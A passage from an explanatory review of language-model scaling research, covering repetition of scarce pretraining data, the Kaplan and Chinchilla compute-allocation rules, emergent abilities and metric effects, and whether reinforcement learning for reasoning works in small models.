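Some valuable text, such as medical papers or court decisions, is too scarce to fill a training run, so developers repeat it and mix it with ordinary web pages. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) tested whether small models can be used to find the best number of repetitions. They repeated 100 million tokens of specialist text and kept the repeated text at 80% of the training data, so more repetitions also meant more web text and a longer run.

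The ranking reversed within a narrow range of sizes. On a collection of mathematical and scientific text, 16 repetitions gave a lower loss than eight at 50 million parameters, but a higher one at 80 million. On text derived from Wikipedia, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24 at 35 million parameters, but a higher one at 80 million. Wang and Kanamori then trained 520-million-parameter models on the mathematical text in two experiments, with six random seeds in each. In all twelve comparisons, eight repetitions gave a lower loss than 16, by about 0.5, and needed half as many tokens.

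To explain the reversals, they describe the loss of a model with N parameters after r repetitions as

L(N, r) = A(N) + N^η·U(r) + N^(η+q)·V(r)

As r rises, U falls because the model trains for longer, and V rises because the model fits the repeated text too closely. If q is positive, the harm from repetition grows faster with model size than the benefit does, so the best number of repetitions is lower for larger models. Under this formula, the ranking of any two repetition counts can reverse only once as model size grows.

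A developer who follows the downward trend may choose too few repetitions, however. When fitted to small models, one simple version of the formula gave four repetitions as the best number for the 520-million-parameter model, but eight worked better. The direction of the trend may also depend on the experiment's design. Wang and Kanamori cite a study that fixed the number of tokens per parameter and found that larger models did best with slightly more repetition.

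Small models were more useful for making a shortlist than for picking a single repetition count. The team used complete loss curves from models with 35 to 80 million parameters to narrow seven possible counts to three for a set of medical papers and three for a set of court decisions. Both shortlists contained the best of the seven counts at 200 million and at 520 million parameters. Reusing the best count from 80 million parameters would have raised the loss at 520 million by 0.85 on the medical papers and 2.5 on the court decisions. The team estimates that the shortlist method, including all the small runs, would take about a third as much compute as testing every count at full size.

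### Dividing compute between parameters and tokens

A fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded from small runs that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is training compute. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3, whose size reflected this advice, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

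Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the analysis at DeepMind with over 400 models, most of them larger than those in the earlier study. They described the loss with separate terms for parameters N and tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Since compute is about 6·N·D, a larger N means a smaller D. The loss is lowest where a small shift of compute from one to the other changes nothing, which requires αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Solving for N gives

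best N ∝ C^(β/(α+β))

The fitted values of α and β were close to each other, so the exponent is about one half. With ten times the compute, parameters and tokens should each grow by a factor of about 3.2.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, more than seven points above Gopher. Other groups have since confirmed that parameters and tokens should grow at similar rates, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), although the best ratio between them seems to depend on data quality.

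### Why the small runs misled

Kaplan and colleagues did not count embedding parameters, the table of numbers that represents each possible token. Pearce and Song (2024) showed in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* that this omission matters a great deal in small models. By their formula, embeddings roughly double the size of a model with 10 million other parameters, but add only about 5% to one with a billion. When they analysed Chinchilla's scaling law over the 2020 study's range of model sizes, without embeddings, they got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78, close to the original 0.73.

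In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) started from the 2020 method and corrected it step by step, using over 900 training runs. Their starting point corresponds to an exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues obtained before adjusting for batch size. The table gives the results on one of two web datasets.

| Version of the method | Exponent for the best number of parameters |
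|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.84 |
| Also counts the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortens the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Also matches the decay of the learning rate to each run | 0.57 |
| Tunes optimizer settings for each size, without decay | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every possible token. Leaving it out understated the compute of the smallest models by about 90% but that of the largest by only about 10%. At every model size, Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens, during which the learning rate gradually rises. For small models, this was at least as long as the best complete training run. Those models needed extra text to get past the warmup, so they seemed to need more text than they should have, and the best amount of text seemed to grow more slowly with compute than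 it really did.

Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed learning rate decay, but it made little difference in these experiments. The other errors were largest in the smallest models, so they changed the slope of the fitted line as well as its height, and the line's error grew when a developer extended it to a large budget.

Small models could have given the right answer. Using five models with fewer than 5 million parameters, Pearce and Song obtained an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Porian and colleagues trained no model larger than about 900 million parameters. However, both teams already knew from larger experiments which answer to look for.

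### Why the error became more expensive

Suppose the two rules agree at some small budget. Beyond it, the 2020 rule makes the model too large by a factor k, which grows as C^0.23, and gives it too little text by the same factor. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) uses an exponent of about 0.35 for both parameters and tokens. With that value, the mistake multiplies the reducible loss by

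(k^0.35 + k^(−0.35)) / 2

The reducible loss of a well-balanced model falls as C^(−0.175), so it is possible to convert this penalty into wasted compute.

| Budget, relative to where the rules agree | Model too large by | Compute needed, relative to a well-balanced model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| 100 times | 2.9× | 1.5× |
| 1,000 times | 4.9× | 2.3× |
| 10,000 times | 8.3× | 4.2× |

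Near the point of agreement, the loss hardly changes with the balance, so a researcher with ten times the compute would struggle to notice that 10% of it was wasted. With ten thousand times the compute, the same mistake wastes more than three quarters of it. These figures are illustrative, but consistent with the factor of 3.7 that Gundlach and colleagues calculate for a 2023 training budget.

### How much recent progress came from better data?

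In small experiments, better data has saved more compute than better model recipes. Researchers took one published model recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOPs. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets ranged from about 9 billion tokens of web pages linked to by Reddit users to far larger collections with trained quality filters. The results, published in September 2026, showed that newer data reduced the compute needed to reach a given average test score by a factor of 12.0, while newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15, much less than the 44 expected if the two gains multiplied.

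The balance could be different at the frontier. The researchers warn that careful filtering may help small models more than large ones, as the filtering studies also suggest, because small models have little capacity to waste. Model recipes could also matter more at large scale. Several changes since 2019, such as additional normalization, help keep very large runs stable, but this benefit isn't visible in small runs that would have been stable anyway.

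The comparison also begins with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it leaves out the switch to transformers, which accounts for most of the progress in Gundlach and colleagues' estimate. It does not cover reinforcement learning either.

The tests probably favoured the newer data too. Developers of web datasets often refine their filters to improve scores on standard benchmarks, and most of the ten tests here were multiple-choice benchmarks of that kind. The Apple study selected pages for their similarity to benchmark questions. Its saving over unfiltered text ranged from a factor of 10.4 on ARC Easy to 1.8 on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The models that did best on the targeted benchmarks came third on a broader set.

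Some go further and argue that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. They point to Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025 that performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 despite a very similar architecture and training setup. But Qwen3 was also trained on a much larger dataset, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from better data rather than more data.

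## Which prompting and fine-tuning methods helped only large models?

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers described five ways of using or adapting an already trained language model that worked much better in large models than in small ones: few-shot prompting, chain-of-thought prompting, instruction tuning, prompt tuning and training on human feedback. The results held for the models tested, but other teams soon got similar benefits from smaller models by changing the training data, the training method or the measure of success. Some of the apparent suddenness of the gains as models grew came from scoring each answer as simply right or wrong.

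### Few-shot prompting

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). A *few-shot* prompt shows the model several solved examples of a task before a new problem, while a *zero-shot* prompt has no examples. Neither changes the model's parameters. Average scores across 42 benchmarks rose with model size for both kinds of prompt, but they rose faster for few-shot prompts, with no clear threshold. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the full-size GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

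Gains on individual tasks looked more abrupt. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected cases in which models stayed near chance up to some size and then did far better. GPT-3 needed 13 billion parameters to add three-digit numbers and 175 billion for four or five digits. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did clearly better.

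Even the largest model available can be too small for a task. With one example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning. GPT-3's developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and proposed trying a different design. Google's PaLM later succeeded on the test with the same general type of design, but only at 540 billion parameters.

The MMLU threshold soon fell. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU despite using less training compute. They attribute this to more training tokens and better data filtering.

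### Chain-of-thought prompting

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added written-out reasoning to the examples in a few-shot prompt. They used the same eight hand-written examples for most of their arithmetic tests. The model imitated the examples and wrote its own steps before answering. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics test.

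| Model | Parameters | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting helps only at around 100 billion parameters, but some smaller models in their tests also improved. The method tripled the 62-billion-parameter PaLM's score on GSM8K. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM improved by 1.5 to 4.3 points on the other four arithmetic tests, and its score on a test of whether sentences about sports are plausible rose from 55.1% to 75.2%.

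Chain-of-thought prompting works only if the reasoning steps are useful and come before the answer. When the prompt made the largest LaMDA write a row of dots instead of reasoning, or give its reasoning after the answer, its GSM8K score stayed at about 6%. Small models tended to write fluent but illogical steps and often never reached a readable answer.

Arithmetic errors also hid part of the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting. On an easier set of word problems, the 20-billion-parameter model UL2 scored 16.6% with direct answers and 19.1% with a chain of thought. When a program recalculated the equations in UL2's reasoning, the score rose to 42.7%, about the same as a LaMDA model seven times its size scored with direct answers.

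Training on written-out steps lowers the threshold much further than prompting does. In one study included in the survey by Wei and colleagues, fine-tuning models to write out the intermediate results of eight-digit additions helped models with as few as 40 million parameters. That is less than a thousandth of the size at which chain-of-thought prompting began to help LaMDA on GSM8K. Addition is a much narrower task than word problems, so the two thresholds are not strictly comparable. But developers have since trained models with only a few billion parameters on worked solutions to general problems, and these models use chains of thought.

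Parameter count has also become a poor predictor of multi-step reasoning ability. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on Korean reasoning problems. Scores stayed near zero across most of the range of training compute, then rose sharply. Qwen2.5, which has 14 billion parameters but was trained on three times as many tokens, outperformed the 32-billion-parameter Exaone 3.5.

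### Instruction tuning

*Instruction tuning* fine-tunes a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, so that it will follow instructions for tasks it was not trained on. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote 62 existing datasets this way, with ten phrasings for each. They sorted the datasets into 12 types, such as translation and reading comprehension, and tested each model on a type left out of its training. Their 137-billion-parameter model, FLAN, outperformed GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither was given examples in the prompt.

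The team then repeated the training at five model sizes. Instruction tuning substantially improved results on unfamiliar tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters, but made them worse at 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. The team suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks might use up a small model's whole capacity, while a large model would have enough left to learn to follow instructions in general.

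Other teams soon obtained the benefit in smaller models. Wei and colleagues note in their survey that T0, a project from the same period, trained smaller models from Google's T5 family to follow instructions. The largest T5 has 11 billion parameters, and the FLAN team tested nothing between 8 and 68 billion, so T0 alone would not contradict the FLAN result. But Google's Flan-T5 models, released in 2022, also improved at sizes well below 8 billion, so limited capacity cannot be the whole explanation. It is hard to tell which change mattered most, because T5 has a different architecture and pretraining objective from FLAN's base model, and the later projects used different collections of tasks.

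Instruction tuning did not always help large models either. The full-size FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tests of commonsense and pronoun understanding. Most of these tests require the model to finish a sentence, which it already learned to do in pretraining, so the instruction adds little.

### Prompt tuning

Fine-tuning a large model separately for every task produces a full-size copy each time. *Prompt tuning* avoids this by keeping the model's parameters fixed and training only a short artificial prompt. The method places k extra lists of numbers in front of those that stand for the input tokens and adjusts their values to maximize

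ln p(correct answer | artificial prompt, input)

Full fine-tuning of the largest T5 trains 11 billion values per task, while adding five lists of 4,096 numbers each and training only those lists trains 20,480.

*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) tested prompt tuning on five sizes of T5 using SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. Prompt tuning did worse than full fine-tuning in smaller models, but the gap narrowed with size and closed at 11 billion parameters. Even in small models, however, it compared well with ordinary few-shot prompting. A prompt-tuned T5-Large outperformed few-shot GPT-3, which is over 220 times larger.

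The smaller models also usually needed prompts longer than one token and well-chosen starting values, neither of which mattered much at 11 billion parameters. T5's pretraining was another problem because it consists of filling gaps marked with special symbols, which gives the model little practice at producing ordinary text. Without further training, the three middle sizes did worse than the smallest, because on many tasks they never learned to give a valid answer and scored zero. Further training on ordinary text, lasting a tenth as long as the original pretraining, made prompt tuning much more reliable. A researcher who tried only a middle-sized, off-the-shelf T5 could easily have concluded that prompt tuning does not work.

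Later variants of prompt tuning did well on smaller models. *Efficient Prompt Tuning by Multi-Space Projection and Prompt Fusion* (2024) reports that its variant outperformed the other methods tested, including full fine-tuning, on T5-Large, which has under a billion parameters. The comparison across model sizes covered only two SuperGLUE tasks, but it suggests that the 11-billion-parameter threshold applied to the simplest form of prompt tuning.

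### Training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with people choosing the better of two answers from a model. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then use its predictions as scores to train the first model by reinforcement learning. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied this method to Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters.

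Bai and colleagues then tested whether the training had damaged other abilities. After it, smaller models scored worse on a wide range of standard benchmarks, a loss the team called an "alignment tax". The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved on zero-shot tests and stayed level on few-shot tests. Programming showed the same pattern, even though the feedback contained little or no code. The team warned that alignment research on small models alone could lead to false conclusions about large ones.

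Two features of the experiment may have exaggerated the contrast. The feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited models of that size best. Bai and colleagues also listed the answer options in the prompt for multiple-choice questions, which tended to raise large models' scores and lower small models' scores. They say this made some improvements with size look misleadingly sudden.

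Training can also lower a model's benchmark scores while making it much more useful to users. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that RLHF made models more helpful to its customers than a hundredfold increase in size did. OpenAI also mixed some pretraining into the reinforcement learning to limit the drop in benchmark scores. How much small models lost therefore depended on both the training method and how performance was measured.

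### Can the choice of metric create a jump?

In their survey, Wei and colleagues call an ability *emergent* if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from small models. They also apply the term to techniques that do nothing, or do harm, below a certain scale. In the 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that researchers had often created the apparent jumps in ability by choosing a strict measure of success.

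Suppose an answer is n tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is

p^n

Real errors are not independent, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the formula describes actual results fairly well. The table shows its predictions for ten-token answers.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
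|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

As per-token accuracy rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the share of fully correct answers rises from about 11% to 60%. The earlier improvement from 0.5 to 0.7 is larger but barely raises that share, and a small test set can hide it completely. On a 100-question test, a model that answers 0.1% of questions correctly will score zero about nine times out of ten.

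Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on arithmetic with four GPT-3 models. The jumps in accuracy became smooth curves when the researchers counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. When they kept the strict measure but used many more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance. They also examined claims of emergence in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of the claimed cases used one of two all-or-nothing measures, exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. The team also produced apparent jumps in small image networks by counting only reconstructions whose error fell below a chosen cutoff.

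*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* offers a similar explanation for its own results, suggesting that errors accumulated over the steps of each problem and that scores on small enough steps would rise smoothly.

### Jumps that remain

Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly left open whether some abilities are emergent. The best evidence for emergence comes from Du and colleagues, who compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size.

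On eight of the datasets, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam and two versions of GSM8K), models stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, then improved gradually. For MMLU and the Chinese exam, Du and colleagues also measured the probability of the correct option, which can rise gradually even while accuracy is flat. That probability began to improve at about the same loss, so the threshold appeared even with the smoother measure.

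A loss threshold does not correspond to a fixed model size. Models with up to 6 billion parameters stayed near chance on all four difficult datasets when trained on no more than 500 billion tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens followed the same curve of score against loss as the 6- and 32-billion-parameter models. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to this text and tokenizer, because both affect the loss.

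A theoretical argument also supports the existence of real thresholds. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers, whatever metric is used. However, the task is artificial, and no one has shown that any of the jumps in language models arose this way.

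Chance in training can produce another kind of jump. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), models that differ only in random seed sometimes fall into two groups, those that learned a task and those that did not. If larger models are more likely to learn it, the average over many seeds rises gradually with model size, even though each model either has the ability or lacks it. Most studies train only one model per size, so they cannot detect this.

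The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also found sharp changes in continuous measures and inside networks. Many of these changes occur during a single training run, so they show that learning can be abrupt, but not that a method needs a model of a particular size.

### What can a small test still detect?

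As DataDecide showed, a finer metric can recover an improvement that the usual score hides. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 30 benchmarks, using the same models. It compared the usual scores with *bits per byte*, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. The table shows how often two training datasets ranked in the same order with 150-million-parameter models as with billion-parameter models.

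| Test | Usual score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 46% | 77% |
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 51% | 90% |
| MBPP (programming) | 68% | 95% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74% | 96% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 73% | 73% |

With the usual score on the mathematics tests, the small models' rankings of datasets predicted the larger models' rankings no better than chance, because the small models solved almost none of the problems. Using bits per byte made the rankings far more consistent. But Heineman and colleagues used bits per byte at both sizes, so the table does not show that a dataset with better bits per byte will lead models to solve more problems.

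A finer metric is less useful when the small model lacks a skill the method depends on. For example, chain-of-thought prompting cannot help much if the model gets most of the steps wrong. A researcher could instead try easier problems, train the small model for longer, or fine-tune it on the method, as in the addition experiment. If the method still fails, the result applies to that model and training recipe, and is weak evidence about a larger model.

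Testing these methods on a large model often takes much less compute than training one. Wei and colleagues discovered the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting by writing examples and running models that were already trained. Someone with access to a large model could have made the same discovery with little compute, but someone limited to small models would probably have missed most of the benefit.

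## Does reinforcement learning for reasoning need a large model to show its value?

Reinforcement learning for reasoning can work on a small model if the model sometimes solves the training problems. The Chinese company DeepSeek failed with two small models before it succeeded with larger ones, which looked like a threshold effect. Other teams have since improved models with a billion parameters or fewer, mostly on easier problems. Rankings can also change during training, as some settings lead for thousands of GPU-hours and then fall behind.

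### How the training works

Developers start with problems whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics question with a numerical solution. The model attempts each problem several times, writing out its reasoning and an answer, and the program marks each answer right or wrong. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Unlike training on human feedback, this doesn't require people to compare answers.

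For the models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per problem. Leaving aside a separate reward for formatting, a right answer earns a reward r of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The *advantage* of an answer determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages it:

advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If only one of the 16 answers is right, it gets an advantage of about 3.9, and each wrong answer gets about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

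Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt. The chance of at least one right answer in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With 16 attempts at a problem, the chance of at least one success is 56% for a model with a success rate of p = 0.05 and 0.16% for one with p = 0.0001. DeepSeek used 32 problems in each training step. At those success rates, the stronger model would learn from about 18 problems per step, while the weaker one would learn from about one problem every 20 steps. To reach the same 56%, the weaker model would need about 8,200 attempts per problem, over 500 times as many.

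Model size does not appear in the formula. A small model might have a success rate of 0.0001 on a competition problem and 0.05 on a school exercise, so the choice of problems can determine whether the method seems to work.

### DeepSeek's early failures

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the 671-billion-parameter base model of DeepSeek-V3. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

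The appendices to *DeepSeek-R1* describe earlier attempts at reinforcement learning with a 7-billion-parameter dense model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Both "consistently failed to yield meaningful improvements" on the AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models tended to repeat themselves and made poor use of the extra reasoning. The team then saw substantial gains with a 32-billion-parameter dense model and with mixture-of-experts models of 230 billion and 671 billion parameters. They concluded that the method depends heavily on model capacity, and advised other researchers to test it on sufficiently large models.

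However, the same appendices also describe a successful run with 7 billion parameters. After about 10,000 updates, Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, scored 22.3% on the AIME. The version its developers tuned to follow instructions scored 7.9%, and OpenAI's much more general GPT-4o scored 9.3%. These comparisons do not include the base model before reinforcement learning, so they do not isolate the gain from that training. Still, 7 billion parameters were evidently enough when the model knew more mathematics.

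The early failures may also have been less complete than they looked. The AIME set has only 30 problems, all hard for a small model, and such a short, all-or-nothing test can hide early progress.

DeepSeek also tried distillation, fine-tuning smaller models on 800,000 samples generated with R1. The table compares distillation with reinforcement learning on the same base model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, by the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt.

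| Training method | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, over 10,000 steps | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Even a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% on the AIME, more than Qwen2-Math-7B after reinforcement learning. Small models can evidently do much of this reasoning once they have examples to learn from, so their main difficulty may be discovering how to reason this way by trial and error. Distillation takes less compute for a developer who already has a strong teacher model, but someone has to train that teacher first.

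### An S-shaped curve

More reinforcement learning can also change which method looks best, even if the model stays the same size. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied this in experiments that took over 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model. They measured the share R of 1,000 held-out mathematics problems that the model solved, and fitted a curve to it:

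R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, in GPU-hours, and R₀ is the share of problems solved at the start. A is the ceiling that the model would approach with unlimited training. M is the point at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. The curve is S-shaped, with slow progress at first, then fast, then slow again. A power law fitted to the longest run predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the model's results levelled off near 65%.

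The table gives the fitted values for four runs. The last two columns, calculated from the formula, give the share of its total gain each run has made by that point.

| Run | Ceiling A | Midpoint M, GPU-hours | B | Gain made by 5,000 GPU-hours | Gain made by 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 | 79% | over 99% |
| Longer answers allowed | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 18% | 94% |
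| Larger batches | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 21% | 93% |
| Larger model | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 | 57% | 98% |

Khatri and colleagues found that longer answers and larger batches overtook the standard settings in longer runs and had higher performance ceilings. A researcher who stopped at 5,000 GPU-hours would probably reject both. The larger model, a mixture of experts with 17 billion active parameters, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's results with a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning compute.

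Many other choices mainly changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling. One exception was the numerical precision of the model's last layer. Increasing it raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in the original recipe, but made little difference to the same model once the team had combined all its improvements.

Khatri and colleagues argue that researchers can identify the better method early by estimating each method's ceiling instead of comparing current scores. In their largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. They also predicted the results of several 16,000-hour runs from the first 8,000 hours. Three repetitions of one recipe gave ceilings that differed by no more than about 0.02, so the gap between 0.610 and 0.645 is probably real.

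"Early" here still means thousands of GPU-hours, and the forecasts extended only to twice the length of the fitted portion of a run. The fits also leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when progress often follows a different pattern. Unstable methods can stop following the curve, as a recipe modelled on DeepSeek's did after about 6,000 GPU-hours. The approach therefore helps a company choose settings for a large run, but is of little use to a researcher with only a few hundred GPU-hours.

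### Gains in smaller models

Tests across many model sizes have found a growing gain instead of a threshold. For *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems, in order of increasing difficulty. The share of unsolved problems fell roughly as a power of compute, with an exponent that depended on the number of parameters N:

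k(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N)

In the formula, K is the highest possible exponent, and N₀ is the model size at which the exponent reaches half of K. Larger models improved faster, but the benefit of size began to level off beyond 32 billion parameters. At equal compute, the 32-billion model led the 72-billion one at first because it could complete more training steps. Curves fitted to the models up to 32 billion predicted well how fast the largest model learned, and the same formula fitted Llama models from 1 to 70 billion. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised the smallest Qwen2.5 model's average score on four benchmarks from 20.6 to 26.8.

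These small models had already been through their developers' full pretraining. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested how much pretraining the method needs. They pretrained a billion-parameter model on text rich in mathematics and applied reinforcement learning at different points during pretraining. After 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised the model's score on GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics test, from about 2% to 18%. By the standard estimate, pretraining up to that point takes 2.4 × 10^19 FLOPs, about a twenty-millionth of Grok 4's estimated training compute. With modern data and methods, then, very little pretraining compute is enough to demonstrate the technique.

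Success was less reliable between 4 and 10 billion tokens of pretraining. Some random seeds failed to improve at all, and the 18% comes from runs that worked. A researcher who tried a single seed could have wrongly concluded that the model was too weak.

Reinforcement learning was also less effective on the harder MATH problems. Bansal and colleagues tried a larger model, with 4 billion parameters, which started with better scores but gained no more from reinforcement learning than the smaller one. They also added 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to the smaller model's pretraining, which produced a much larger gain. The base model's chance of solving a problem in several attempts predicted its results after reinforcement learning well, as the formula for repeated attempts would suggest.

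Even models with 20 million parameters can benefit from reinforcement learning if the task is narrow enough. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on human chess games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The reinforcement learning increased the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt at all four model sizes, up to 680 million parameters. Models with a lower pretraining loss also did better after reinforcement learning.

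The chess study found that the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning grows with the total compute budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, it rose from 5% to 32%. At the lowest budgets, nearly all the compute was better used for pretraining, so a test there would make reinforcement learning look like a minor addition. Shen and colleagues also doubt that short runs can reveal the ceiling of the S-shaped curve. Most of their runs ended well before levelling off, so they fitted straight lines to the early part instead.

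Small models have more trouble when they must use tools over many steps and receive a reward only for final success. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model made little clear progress early in such training, while a 7-billion-parameter model learned quickly. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that most results on search-tool use come from models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and calls it an open question whether they transfer to models with fewer than one billion.

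Some refinements of reinforcement learning also help larger models more. *Composition-RL* (2026), which combines existing problems into new ones, reports average gains of 3.3 points at 4 billion parameters, 4.3 at 14 billion and 10.5 at 30 billion. The largest model is a mixture of experts that performed worse overall than the dense 14-billion-parameter model, so size may not explain its bigger gain. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) tested a different method, which improved first-attempt scores at every size. When models had several attempts, the method clearly helped at 4 and 8 billion parameters but had mixed effects at 0.6 and 1.7 billion.

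### New abilities or better use of old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. They usually test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right.

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. Given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, but the trained model would solve only the first. Training has made the model much more useful, but it has also reduced the range of problems the model can solve.

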